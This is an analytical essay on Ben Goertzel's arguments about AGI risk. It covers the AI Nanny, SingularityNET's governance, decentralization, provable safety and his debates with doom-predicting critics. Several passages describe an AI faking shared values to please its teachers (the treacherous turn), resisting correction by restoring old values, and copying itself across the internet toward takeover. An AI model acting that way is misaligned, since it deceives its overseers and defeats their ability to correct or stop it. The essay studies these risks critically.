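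This is a reasonable objection to the paperclip story, but the danger doesn't depend on permanent goals. A mind whose goals change from year to year still needs energy and materials, and it can kill people for a goal it would later have given up. If no fixed goal can limit an intelligence, the goal of keeping humans alive can't limit it either. Goertzel's own example of open-ended growth is evolution, which he calls "extremely cruel and wasteful" and which replaced the dinosaurs with mammals. Weinbaum told him that orthogonality is a deep misunderstanding because competence and goals develop together and shape each other. That may be true, but if goals change with competence, a mind far more competent than ours might have very different goals.

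Goertzel concluded that people should ask how to take part in the growth of the next kinds of intelligence, so that they can feel "part of what is to come", and stop asking how to make an AGI keep its first goals forever. This will appeal to people who hope to merge with machines, but it offers much less to anyone who wants to stay human.

### What it would take for them to become kind

Goertzel still holds the hunch he had in 2004 that such minds would tend towards compassion. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes him applying it to a GOLEM-like system with changeable goals. He sees "no rational reason" to expect such a system to become a megalomaniac.

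This would protect people only if minds became compassionate from the imperfect starting points that engineers will give them. The tendency towards compassion would have to outweigh any advantage a mind could gain from being ruthless. That compassion would have to extend to humans as they are, not just to joy in general, and develop before the mind could do irreparable harm.

In 2016 Goertzel defended two theses about AGI values. The value learning thesis is that if people teach an AGI human values through shared experience while its intelligence rises towards the human level, it will probably adopt those values genuinely. The value evolution thesis is that an AGI that starts with human-like values and keeps modifying itself will end up in roughly the same future states as humans who gradually increase their own intelligence. Goertzel did not claim to have proved either thesis, but he considered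 them more solid than Bostrom's two theses and more relevant to the AGIs that people will build.

The word "genuinely" raises the problem of the treacherous turn again, because teachers would have to distinguish an AGI that shares their values from one that has learned to please them. Human values are not always safe either, as Goertzel and Pitt recognised when they advised against giving a powerful AGI human motives. Even if true, the value evolution thesis implies only that AGIs will turn out about as well as enhanced humans would, and people who choose not to enhance themselves could reasonably fear both.

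Competition among AGIs could also work against compassion. In his reply to Bostrom, Goertzel argued that an AGI free to create any successor it liked would probably defeat one that insisted on successors with the same identity and goals. He meant this as an objection to Omohundro, who expected advanced AIs to preserve themselves and their goals. But an AGI that insisted on successors kind to humans would have the same disadvantage. Goertzel doubted that powerful AGIs would compete much, but he hoped different people would build many of them for different purposes, which would make competition more likely.

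Goertzel has since tried to make the persistence of goals measurable. In his 2026 essay *Goals That Grow Back*, he says that a mind truly possesses a goal if its memories and habits would rebuild the goal after somebody deleted its explicit statement. Changes and damage push the mind away from its goal, and repair brings it back. In a simplified version of his model, each round of change adds a distance c, and repair then removes a share r of the total distance. The mind settles at a distance of c(1 − r)/r, which is c if repair removes half the distance each time and 9c if it removes a tenth. Better repair therefore keeps the mind closer to its goal, however many changes it goes through. But the calculation is the same whether the goal is compassion or paperclips. A reader of the essay also pointed out that a mind with a deeply rooted value might treat an attempt to correct it as damage and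 restore the old value.

### The AI Nanny

Goertzel accepted one kind of slowdown. In 2011, and again in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), he developed his proposal for an "AI Nanny", a new version of the slightly superhuman guardian he had called AI Big Brother in 2004. According to the Alignment Forum, the Nanny would be connected to a global surveillance network and control humanity's robots. It would delay the Singularity until people understood how to bring about a good one, or prevent it permanently. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, humans could prompt the Nanny to reinterpret its goals, and it would hand over control to another AI at a preset time.

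Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Their objection is hard to answer because the Nanny would have to understand what counts as harm, keep its goals, accept correction, and give up power on schedule. A mistake in any of these would affect the whole world. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin similarly calls Goertzel's Nanny superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler, more human-like overseer.

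If real minds outgrow their first goals, as Goertzel argued in his reply to Bostrom, the Nanny might also outgrow its own, including the goal of stepping down. He could answer that he would keep its intelligence limited, and that only much greater minds change so radically. But he also stressed how often ordinary humans change their goals, and the Nanny might have to keep the same goals for generations.

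The Nanny is also hard to reconcile with his dislike of central control. In the 2015 paper he attacked "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small elite can be trusted to build AGI. He quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called Bostrom's restricted project "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few people in charge. One could ask the same about whoever writes the Nanny's goals. Yet Goertzel defended the Nanny in the same paper. He conceded that it would in a sense be "a kind of 'police state'", though one with compassionate ethics and an end to material scarcity. Two years later he committed himself to decentralization by founding SingularityNET.

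Goertzel had suggested two ways to combine an overseer with freedom. The first was that something like a Nanny might emerge on its own from "sousveillance", in which ordinary people do the watching with the help of AI. It would have no single owner, but nobody could be sure of its goals or make it step down. The second, described in *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010), was based on a plan he had drawn up at nineteen for a world of small city-states, each free to live as it liked. A weak central government would stop them from invading one another or imprisoning their citizens, and he now thought a benevolent superhuman AI might fill that role.

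A government of that kind could leave most of what happens inside a city-state alone, but the Nanny would have to watch what people did with their computers, because a single laboratory might endanger everyone. It would have to stop them from turning published AGI code, such as OpenCog's, into something more powerful than the Nanny.

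## SingularityNET and the argument that decentralized AGI is safer, 2017–2026

SingularityNET is an attempt to build AGI with nobody in charge, whereas the AI Nanny would have put one machine in charge of everyone's computers. Decentralized AGI here means AGI that many parties build and run on shared open software and networks, with no single owner. Goertzel considers this fairer than leaving AGI to a company or a government, and many people who fear AGI might agree. His claim that it is also safer is much more controversial. His own organisation offers some evidence, since it has tried for years to share control of an AGI project.

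### One request through the marketplace

SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, such as programs that translate text or analyse images. Developers list their services, and customers pay for them with a digital token. The listings and payments go on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies so that no single computer can change it unnoticed. SingularityNET's old developer wiki describes the marketplace's main parts.

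Suppose a developer has a program that translates Portuguese into English. She publishes it in the registry, a public list on the blockchain. The entry is short, and details such as the program's network address and price per call are in a separate file on IPFS, a network for sharing files without a central server. She also runs a small program called the daemon alongside the translator, which handles customers and payments.

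A publisher in Boston finds the translator on a website that displays the registry. He deposits ten tokens in the escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it by fixed rules, and sets aside one of them in a payment channel that only this developer can draw on. When his software sends a page for translation, it attaches a signed promise to pay. The daemon checks the signature and the channel's balance, passes the page to the translator, and returns the English text. Each promise covers the total owed so far, so if a page costs 0.01 of a token, the promise is for 0.01 after the first page, 0.02 after the second and 0.30 after the thirtieth. Because every blockchain transaction incurs a fee, the developer submits only the last promise and collects 0.30 for all thirty pages. If she never claims it, the publisher can take his token back after a set time.

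The customer can also be another program. A translation program that receives a scanned letter might pay a second service to turn the image into text first. The project's first white paper, as quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, promoted AI agents' ability to "exchange work and subcontract" in this way. SingularityNET's developers hoped that the agents would form longer and smarter chains until general intelligence emerged from the network. Goertzel had described minds as societies of small cooperating agents since before Webmind, and SingularityNET applied that idea to an open market.

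The blockchain stores the listing and handles the payment, but it doesn't decentralize the translation itself, which runs on the developer's computer or on one she rents. The customer can't see which program did the work. If an AGI on this network needed ten thousand processors, whoever owned the processors could switch it off or change the software running on them.

Relatively few people seem to have wanted the marketplace. In 2024 an elected council and several colleagues reviewed the whole organisation in SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint* and concluded that the marketplace strategy had not taken off. Many developers funded by the project's Deep Funding programme never used SingularityNET's tools, and usually took their finished products elsewhere. API Evangelist's *SingularityNET*, a 2026 entry in a directory of software interfaces, rates the documentation as readable by people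 but of little use to machines, a drawback for a marketplace where machines are meant to find one another. The project is still active, however, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records a change to the daemon's code on 1 March 2026.

### The token sale and the alliance

SingularityNET funded its platform by selling a token called AGI in December 2017, raising about $36 million. In a second white paper, from 2019, the foundation that runs the project promised to hand over power to token holders gradually, with one vote per token. Holders would decide minor changes in the first two years and major ones from the third. From the fifth year, a major change would need 65 per cent approval. The foundation later replaced the AGI token with AGIX, which holders could spend on services and use to vote.

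In 2024 the foundation agreed to merge its token, AGIX, with those of Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which had built a market for data. Together they formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. SingularityNET's token holders approved the merger in April, and Fetch.ai's token, FET, replaced AGIX in July, according to The Grid's directory profile *SingularityNET*. The three organisations remained separate. Under the plan, a council with two members from each would decide on releases of the common token, and admitting a new member would require approval from both the council and the token holders.

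Ocean Protocol, a founding member, announced its withdrawal from the alliance in October 2025. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of selling tokens meant for its community, and Ocean denied wrongdoing. The dispute was about money and had little to do with how to build a superintelligence, but it suggests that several independent organisations may find it hard to govern one jointly. SingularityNET stayed in the alliance. Alchemy's directory listing, *SingularityNET*, describes the project as building a blockchain designed for AI, a service that rents out graphics processors, and a site for launching AI agents.

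### Who decides

The merger vote shows fairly clearly that power lay with the foundation in 2024. Only the foundation could call a vote, and it chose which wallets counted. It negotiated the deal in private, announced it, and put it to token holders, who could accept or reject it but not amend it. They had to vote before they could read the merged body's constitution. The merger went ahead although the elected Supervisory Council publicly opposed the foundation's position.

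One vote per token favours large holders. If people vote with only a tenth of all tokens, someone voting with 6.5 per cent of the supply has 65 per cent of the votes and can pass any motion alone.

The foundation also controlled most of the money. Under the plan then in force, it received half of the tokens newly created each month. Deep Funding received 30 per cent, and six smaller funds shared the rest. But the foundation also approved spending by Deep Funding and four of the smaller funds, which gave it final control over 94.5 per cent of the new tokens. Token holders had endorsed this plan in a non-binding vote. SingularityNET's blueprint attributes strategy to the foundation's leadership, "particularly Dr. Ben Goertzel", and describes the process as fully centralized.

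The council was an interested party that had just lost a public argument, and fewer than a hundred voters had elected it. But a foundation employee was among the blueprint's four main authors, and most of their complaints concern matters that insiders could easily check, such as who signs for which wallet. They also gave the organisation credit where they saw real self-government. Token holders vote on Deep Funding grants, and a volunteer programme called the Ambassadors runs its own affairs by consensus. They presented the blueprint as part of a gradual handover that the organisation wanted to finish before AGI arrives, but by 2024 it had not handed over decisions about AGI.

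The SingularityNET foundation also kept control of safety, with no independent body overseeing the ethics or safety of its AGI work. It was drafting a framework for managing risk and had started a public ethics project, but the project was underfunded and apparently had no binding power. The council complained that SingularityNET kept spending more on development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety". It suggested that one measure of success should be whether internal checks had stopped at least one foundation project on ethical or safety grounds. This is a good test because an oversight body that has never stopped a project may lack the power to do so.

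The people building this system also have a financial stake in it. The foundation's income depends on the price of a token, and its chief executive and finance chief previously set the budget taking the market into account. Token holders gain if buyers believe that decentralized AGI is close and will turn out well, and lose if governments halt AGI research. Goertzel held his views about AGI risk long before he had a token to sell, so the money can't have caused them, though it gives him a reason not to change them.

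### Hyperon and the frontier models

The marketplace mostly trades in narrow AI. For AGI, Goertzel relies mainly on OpenCog Hyperon, a new version of the OpenCog framework that his teams at SingularityNET and a related company, TrueAGI, are developing.

Hyperon's core is the Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge in the form of a metagraph. A link in an ordinary graph joins two points, but a link in a metagraph can join several points or other links. Hyperon could therefore record "Maria believes that the bridge is unsafe" as a link between Maria and the whole statement about the bridge, and a second link could record why somebody doubts her.

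Developers write programs in MeTTa, short for "Meta Type Talk", and each program is stored as part of the same metagraph. A MeTTa program can search the metagraph for a pattern and rewrite what it finds, including other programs. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) therefore presents MeTTa as both a tool for human programmers and the lowest-level language in which Hyperon would think. Most programming languages keep programs separate from the data they work on, but Hyperon's designers want to remove that separation so that the system can examine and improve its own methods.

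*OpenCog Hyperon* describes a plan to run several kinds of reasoning on this common store. To assess Maria's bridge, a neural network might analyze photographs of the cracks, and a probabilistic logic system might combine the result with old inspection reports. An evolutionary method could breed small programs that predict which bridges fail. Another mechanism would select which parts of the store should get attention. Each method could use the unfinished work of the others, and Goertzel expects the combination to achieve what none could alone.

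That remains a hope. Hyperon is working software with an ambitious research plan, but it has no public results comparable to those of the leading neural models. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published in September 2026 by the AGI Society, the association behind the AGI conferences that Goertzel started, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with past proposals for testing general intelligence. It includes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one that kept its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels. It also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

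Goertzel wrote in 2025 that scaled-up language models would "of course" not become AGI, because they lack the right cognitive architecture. The Astra results make it harder to believe that a small project with a different design will reach AGI first, but they don't refute him. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, cautions that a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Goertzel also prefers Hyperon because he wants a mind built for self-understanding and moral agency rather than for predicting the next word. Even if such a mind would be safer, building it a few years after someone else's AGI could not make that earlier AGI safer.

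### Many owners and good goals

Goertzel argues that decentralized AGI would be safer for several reasons. If many people with different interests build and govern it, they are unlikely to give it a narrow goal. Outsiders can find flaws in open code. No small group can seize the system and use it against everyone else. And an AGI that works in education, medicine and science will learn good values from that work.

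In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt presented their preference for openness as an intuition. They accepted that there were counterarguments, and that nobody could rigorously weigh the benefits of openness against the danger of terrorists building something terrible from open code. By 2025 Goertzel was more confident and called decentralized development "technically safer", though he added that nothing could guarantee a good outcome.

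He observes that stories of catastrophe tend to begin with a single builder. Thousands or millions of people are less likely to agree on a destructive goal. A general who wanted a weapon, for example, would have to persuade everybody else. Decentralization therefore offers real protection if the danger lies in what the owner wants.

In the argument that AGI could cause human extinction, however, the builders mean well but fail to specify what they want. Letting a million people vote on an AGI's goals doesn't help engineers make it pursue those goals. Voting may also make the goals harder to specify, since somebody has to combine a million conflicting wishes into one set of instructions, and Goertzel's own method for doing so left the weights unspecified.

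Token holders are also a poor sample of humanity, because they chose to buy a speculative asset and most obviously share an interest in its price. SingularityNET's own council made a similar point. It thought decentralized governance was essential to beneficial AGI, but that open code and a blockchain were no substitute for including the people AGI will affect, which means everyone. It also complained that nobody was asking what "beneficial" meant, or for whom.

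### Open code and its readers

Goertzel and Pitt supported the claim about scrutiny with a saying from open-source programming, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A company's staff may miss, or have reasons to ignore, a flaw that a stranger would quickly report. Outside theorists also need to see a design to criticise it.

Public code review works for much ordinary software, though not always quickly. The Heartbleed flaw remained for about two years in OpenSSL, open code that much of the web relied on for security. Review requires people who read the code and understand it. In 2024 SingularityNET's council found too few AI developers among the volunteers and grant recipients who might have done this work.

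Unlike with ordinary software, much of what an AI does depends on what it has learned, so a reviewer could read every line of its code and still not know how it will behave. Hyperon may be easier to review than a neural network because it stores at least some of its knowledge as explicit statements. But it is also meant to rewrite its own programs, and after enough rewriting, it would no longer be running the code that volunteers checked.

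Open AI models also differ from open-source software such as OpenSSL in whether users want the fixes. When somebody finds a security hole in OpenSSL, nearly everyone who uses it wants the corrected version, but a person who uses an open AI model to attack hospitals does not want a version that refuses to help. Openness helps people find flaws in the model, but it gives them no way to make a hostile user install the fix.

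### A system nobody can seize

Goertzel's case is much stronger on the question of power. He and Pitt were deeply sceptical of elites who claim to know what is best for everybody, "even if they are genuine saints". The leaders of a secret project may become corrupt, an army may seize it, or a member may defect with the work. Restricting AGI to a few people therefore protects the world only as long as they remain honest and able to keep control of it. Anyone who fears a permanent tyranny, which is also an existential risk, has reason to take this argument seriously.

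If an AGI ran on thousands of independent machines so that nobody could take it over, nobody could switch it off either if it started to do harm. SingularityNET may still be centralized enough for its foundation to halt Hyperon's development, but then somebody could also capture the foundation. Goertzel has to trade off protection against takeover and the ability to stop an AGI, unless he finds a shutdown method that the public could use but a small group couldn't use to control the system.

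Nobody can recall open software once people have copied it. If 100 groups each have an independent 1 per cent chance of using their copy recklessly, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 500 groups it is over 99 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real groups influence one another. A reckless group might also do little damage if more careful people had stronger systems for defence. A leaked closed model can't be recalled either, and Goertzel can fairly say that secrecy only postpones the problem, though the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

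Another of Goertzel and Pitt's answers to the fear of misuse was that in 2012 the public already had access to knowledge about many dangerous technologies, but terrorists made little use of it. They thought the reason was social, since the people who join terrorist groups can seldom turn published research into a working device. They admitted they couldn't say how far this protection went.

AI weakens the protection that Goertzel and Pitt relied on, because it can supply some of the missing skill. The owner of a closed model can refuse suspicious requests and cut off customers who misuse it, but nobody can do that to a person who runs an open model on his own machine. The protection therefore weakens further as open models improve.

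In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom also examined how openness affects competition. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, and openness about safety methods and goals to probably help in the long term too. He was more worried about sharing code and scientific results, because this lets rivals catch up. For example, a careful project with a twelve-month lead could do six months of necessary safety work and still finish first. If publishing everything cut its lead to two months, it would have to shorten the safety work or let someone else win.

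This is a direct problem for Goertzel's plan for slow early self-improvement. A company with a secret design could at least impose that pace on its own system, but anyone impatient could copy an open project's code, remove the restraint, and move ahead. Goertzel might answer that a race among many open projects is healthier than one between two armies. That may be true, but either race would leave little time for caution.

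### Values learned at work

Goertzel's last reason is that the work an AGI does as it develops will shape its values. In 2025 he expected systems that teach children, treat patients or do research to develop better values than systems that serve a single company's profits or an army's success. This continues his view, which he had defended since 2010, that people should raise an AGI rather than program its ethics.

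Working as a doctor seems to make some people kinder, though others become callous. An AI's good work with patients doesn't show that it cares about them, so Bostrom's treacherous turn is again the problem. Useful work could still expose failures that laboratory tests would miss, so Goertzel is right to want an AGI to do some before it becomes very powerful.

It is less clear why the work has to be decentralized, since students and doctors also use commercial models. An open market provides whatever people will pay for, whether that is tutoring, fraud or surveillance. SingularityNET's founders intended its economic rules to reward beneficial services, but somebody has to decide which services are beneficial. If the foundation decides, the network has a central authority, and if token holders decide, the largest holders will have the most say.

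### What AGI researchers expected in 2009

In March 2009, Goertzel, his father Ted Goertzel and the risk researcher Seth Baum surveyed AGI researchers at the AGI-09 conference in Washington and asked which kind of developer they would trust. They published the highlights in Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, and the full study in Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), *How long until human-level AI?*.

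The survey had only 21 respondents. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, six led research at independent AI or information technology organisations, two were researchers at large corporations, one was an administrator at a non-profit organisation, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were actively doing AI research. Respondents considered three scenarios, in which the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. For each scenario, they estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity.

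Their answers varied widely. Four of the 21 put the probability above 60 per cent whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought the developer mattered, but they disagreed about which one was most dangerous. Some were more afraid of the AGI itself. Others were more afraid of the people who would control it, which gives them more reason to care who builds it.

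The survey therefore gives Goertzel's argument little support, even though he was one of its authors and was building an open-source AGI himself. It is also weak evidence against the argument, because an "open-source project" could be a few people with a public code repository, far from government by millions of stakeholders, and a bad outcome need not mean extinction. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. One might expect them to worry less about its dangers too, which makes the four pessimists more striking. Two years later, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat asked people from the 2011 conference a simpler question. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of more than 200 registered participants replied, and about 85 per cent of them expected AGI to benefit humankind.

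The researchers surveyed in 2009 also considered the effect of giving AGI research $100 billion a year, and most expected little benefit. Several feared that so much money would attract administrators and crowd out unusual ideas, and they recommended spreading modest sums among many groups, much as Deep Funding later did. Many thought that progress depended on a few dedicated people finding the right theory. If they had been right, a project like OpenCog would have had a fair chance against far richer rivals. In 2026, of the three developers in the survey, the profit-seeking private company looks the most likely to build AGI first.

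## Goertzel against pauses and predictions of doom, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians and newspaper readers were discussing a danger that Goertzel had been arguing about since the mailing-list days. He opposed the proposals to slow AI down that soon followed. He thought human-level AGI was only a few years away, but he didn't think the language models causing the alarm would become AGI.

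### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on technological risks to humanity, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (2023) reported the letter's warning of an "out-of-control race" to build ever stronger systems. *FLI open letter* lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories, along with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not have affected other AI research or products already on the market, which made the request narrower than many people assumed.

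Goertzel did not sign. A month later, in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023), he replied that the institute was biased towards AI's risks and neglected its benefits. His alternative, given in the second half of the title, was to "Open It Up For Real".

He also had little reason to find the letter urgent. In January, Goertzel had asked whether ChatGPT was real progress towards human-level AGI and answered "not much, perhaps just a teensy bit". If he was right, a six-month halt to larger language models would hardly have delayed AGI or the cures he expected from it, so his old argument about killing his grandmother did not apply. The signatories' case also didn't depend on AGI being close, since they were concerned about the risks from systems with "human-competitive intelligence", which a language model might have without being an AGI. On benefits, they argued that people could spend a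 long "AI summer" putting the existing systems to good use while society adapted.

No laboratory paused. Six months later the physicist Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". More than 30,000 people had signed, but Tegmark said he had not expected the companies to stop. The outcome fits Goertzel's 2010 prediction that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress. It is weaker evidence about a compulsory halt, because a rule that binds every company might work if each one keeps going out of fear of the others.

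In November 2023 Goertzel published a manifesto for "Beneficial General Intelligence", in which he said he was working to bring it about "sooner rather than later" and that his readers probably should be too.

### The demand for proof

In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed a family of methods for building AI with mathematical guarantees. Its seventeen authors included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro was a friend of Goertzel, who had long disputed his argument about resource-seeking machines.

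The approach has three parts. A formal specification defines which effects of the AI count as safe. A world model predicts what the AI's actions will do. A verifier then checks a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI will meet the specification, at least with some required probability. For an AI that runs a city's water supply, the specification might require chlorine to stay within certain limits, and the world model would describe pipes, pumps and chemistry.

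Everything depends on the first two parts. Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the chance of unsafe water is at most one in a million per year. If there is also a one in 200 chance that the model omits something important, the real risk could be as high as

0.000001 + 0.005 = 0.005001,

or about half a per cent. The proof has removed one source of failure, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model. The specification can fail too, since water with the right amount of chlorine may still contain lead.

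Goertzel titled his response, dated 21 May 2024, "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In 2010 he had thought only that proofs of AGI safety were infeasible. An infeasible standard could plausibly also do harm. An operator might trust a certified system with too much because its proof covered the wrong property, or a government might ban every AGI except those of the few organisations able to afford certification.

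He explained his doubts about proof at length two years later, to Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. In his view, the main obstacle is describing the human world formally. Language models are already good at writing formal proofs with proof-checking software, and engineers can formally describe an AI's design, but nobody has a workable formal model of people and what can happen to them. But he thought Omohundro's idea of replacing the world's software with formally verified code was a very good one, and complained that hardly anyone was funding it, though he doubted it would reliably stop a rogue AGI from forming.

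Supporters of the approach start from security. In *Provably safe AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, one proponent argued that engineers should treat an AGI as a full adversary, and that only mathematical proof and the laws of physics offer absolute guarantees against it. Even a superintelligence can't prove a falsehood, which is a good reason to put proven locks on a few dangerous things, such as DNA synthesisers, where the lock's function can be specified fairly precisely. It is weaker support for the idea that anyone could define "safe" for an AGI that advises governments.

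Proving code correct has become much easier. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic code verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI systems that had to write a program and prove it correct succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent of the time in Lean, which mathematicians use. These results weaken the old complaint that formal proof is too laborious, but they do not answer Goertzel's main objection, because each program came with a precise statement of what it should do.

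Goertzel told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of goals in self-modifying systems. He had convinced himself that a compassionate, suitably designed AGI would probably stay compassionate once it was intelligent enough, because it could simulate the consequences of changing its own code before doing so. He could not show this for a system that had only just reached human intelligence, so his mathematics helps least in the period when he sees the greatest danger of both suffering and extinction. He said that this period lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when governments and companies will fight over machines that they can still control.

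### The reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In the book's extinction scenario, an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories, and releases self-replicating nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the Earth. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Goertzel replied on 1 October. He said his reply had "largely the same upshot" as his 2010 post, but he now relied on evidence from animals and language models as well as on intuition.

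His first argument, which he had already made to Muehlhauser in 2012, is that people will raise AGIs as "mind children" rather than pick minds at random. The AGIs would start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. When Shapira said that much of a child's compassion is innate, Goertzel agreed that the capability is built in and said that a good upbringing brings it out. For an AGI, he said, engineers would have to supply a design with motivation at its core, an ability to understand itself and others, and compassion among its top goals. He expected this to be about as hard as other large engineering projects. This answer is clearer than the one he gave in 2010, when he did not explain why an AGI would respond to upbringing. However, the pessimists' main argument is that nobody knows how to put compassion among a mind's top goals and be sure that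 it is compassion. He lists this as a requirement without showing how to meet it.

He also repeats his old complaint that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure optimization, and he expects a self-improving mind to outgrow any single obsession. Shapira answered with what he called a Moore's law for goal achievement. He argued that computers can get faster without hurting anybody, but agents that get better at achieving goals share one world, so one agent's success may rule out another's. Goertzel called this a "childish and irrelevant" way to look at the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at tag, but that hardly sums up his life. But Goertzel is fond of his daughter, and an agent without such affection could harm people while pursuing some other goal, as a developer might take a playground for its land without caring who wins at tag.

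Goertzel's third argument concerns orthogonality. He says that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also more caring, and humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals do. But intelligence may not be the cause. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, so natural selection could have favoured caring behaviour in them whatever their intelligence. Octopuses are intelligent but solitary, and human compassion has spread alongside factory farming. A superintelligence would also have a different origin from any animal, so even a firm rule about mammals might not apply to it.

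The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares Goertzel's doubt but not his conclusion. After reading a draft of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote in a post of the same name that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". He also suspected that the book's nanotechnology story overlooked practical bottlenecks. But he thought that a reader who accepted only a quarter of the book should still want governments to be more cautious. Even if all of Goertzel's arguments against near-certain doom succeed, they don't count against that position.

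Finally, he argues that because AGI is coming anyway, frightening people will either drive the work underground, into the hands of the least scrupulous, or produce regulations that hand control to a small elite. He thinks the alarm also draws attention away from the years of transition, when machines may take jobs faster than new ones appear and countries that can't afford a basic income may face terrorism and fascist crackdowns. An AGI that develops in such a world may turn out badly. His argument has some historical support. Under his post on the book, Aaronson remarked that Yudkowsky's warnings had helped to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so may have hastened what he feared. But the people those warnings frightened were still free to build AI, and a law that stopped them would have had a different effect, for better or worse.

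A reader of the reply raised the more basic objection that Goertzel describes Yudkowsky and Soares as treating beneficial AGI as impossible, when their claim is conditional. They predict that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence using anything remotely like current methods, in which engineers train neural networks on huge amounts of data rather than designing them in detail. The reader, who has worked on AGI for decades and also distrusts neural networks, broadly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares.

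Read this way, the book is partly in line with Goertzel's own views. He too thinks that the leading companies are building the wrong kind of mind, and he designs Hyperon to be easier to inspect. In principle, Yudkowsky could be right about superintelligence grown from today's models and Goertzel right about superintelligence built from Hyperon. But Hyperon partly relies on neural networks, so the book's warning may cover it. Goertzel also wants everyone to carry on, including the companies whose methods he dislikes. When Shapira asked what he would do with a dial that made every AI research group in the world twice as fast, Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expected to reach AGI before the others and would then get there sooner.

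Doubling every developer's speed would keep them in the same order, but it would halve the time everyone has to work out how to raise an AGI well. That time is already short by Goertzel's own estimates. He expects human-level AGI around 2029, a system significantly beyond humans six to twelve months later, and one far beyond them a year or two after that. If progress after human-level AGI also doubled in speed, the six to twelve months would shrink to three to six.

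### What he would and would not concede

Shapira, who is much more pessimistic than Goertzel, split the case for doom into the questions of whether a superintelligence could kill everyone and whether it would. Goertzel immediately agreed that it could, and added that an AI less intelligent than a human could too, if somebody connected faulty code to a great power's weapons.

Goertzel would not give a serious probability of catastrophe without AGI. When Shapira pressed him, he offered "π percent", because pi is a nice number, and would say only that the chance is higher than 0.01 per cent, given nuclear weapons, future bioweapons and the people in charge of them. Shapira replied that the number matters because a dangerous AGI may be worth trying as a last resort if civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of destroying itself this century anyway, but caution looks better if the chance is 10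 per cent. Goertzel answered that the range of reasonable estimates is too wide to be useful, and that a figure would not change what he does. The first point is defensible, but the second is harder to reconcile with his view that AGI may be the only way to stop humanity from annihilating itself, since that view is a claim about these odds.

Goertzel had suspected since 2004 that minds tend towards compassion as they grow. In his most important concession, he told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate "even if it starts off kind of nasty". He could argue only that an AGI which starts out good will probably stay good. He therefore no longer assumes that a bad start will be corrected, and thinks the outcome depends on who builds the first AGI and how competently. He fears that these people will be thinking mainly about wealth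 and power.

That brings Goertzel close to some of the people he criticises, but he still disputes how much has to go right. In his 2026 post *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he separates a "warm" sense of alignment, in which an AI shares our values, from a "cold" one, in which it never does anything horrible to us. He argues that survival requires only the second, which he calls "acatastrophe", and that an AI with alien tastes in art and metaphysics could meet it. The distinction weakens the argument that a small error in copying human values must be fatal. But an AI would still need a good deal of human judgement to recognise what counts as horrible. Goertzel also objects to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's hope of giving AI "maternal instincts", because instilling something so human is the hardest version of the problem, though his own comparison with raising children is open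 to a similar objection.

### Amodei's call to slow down

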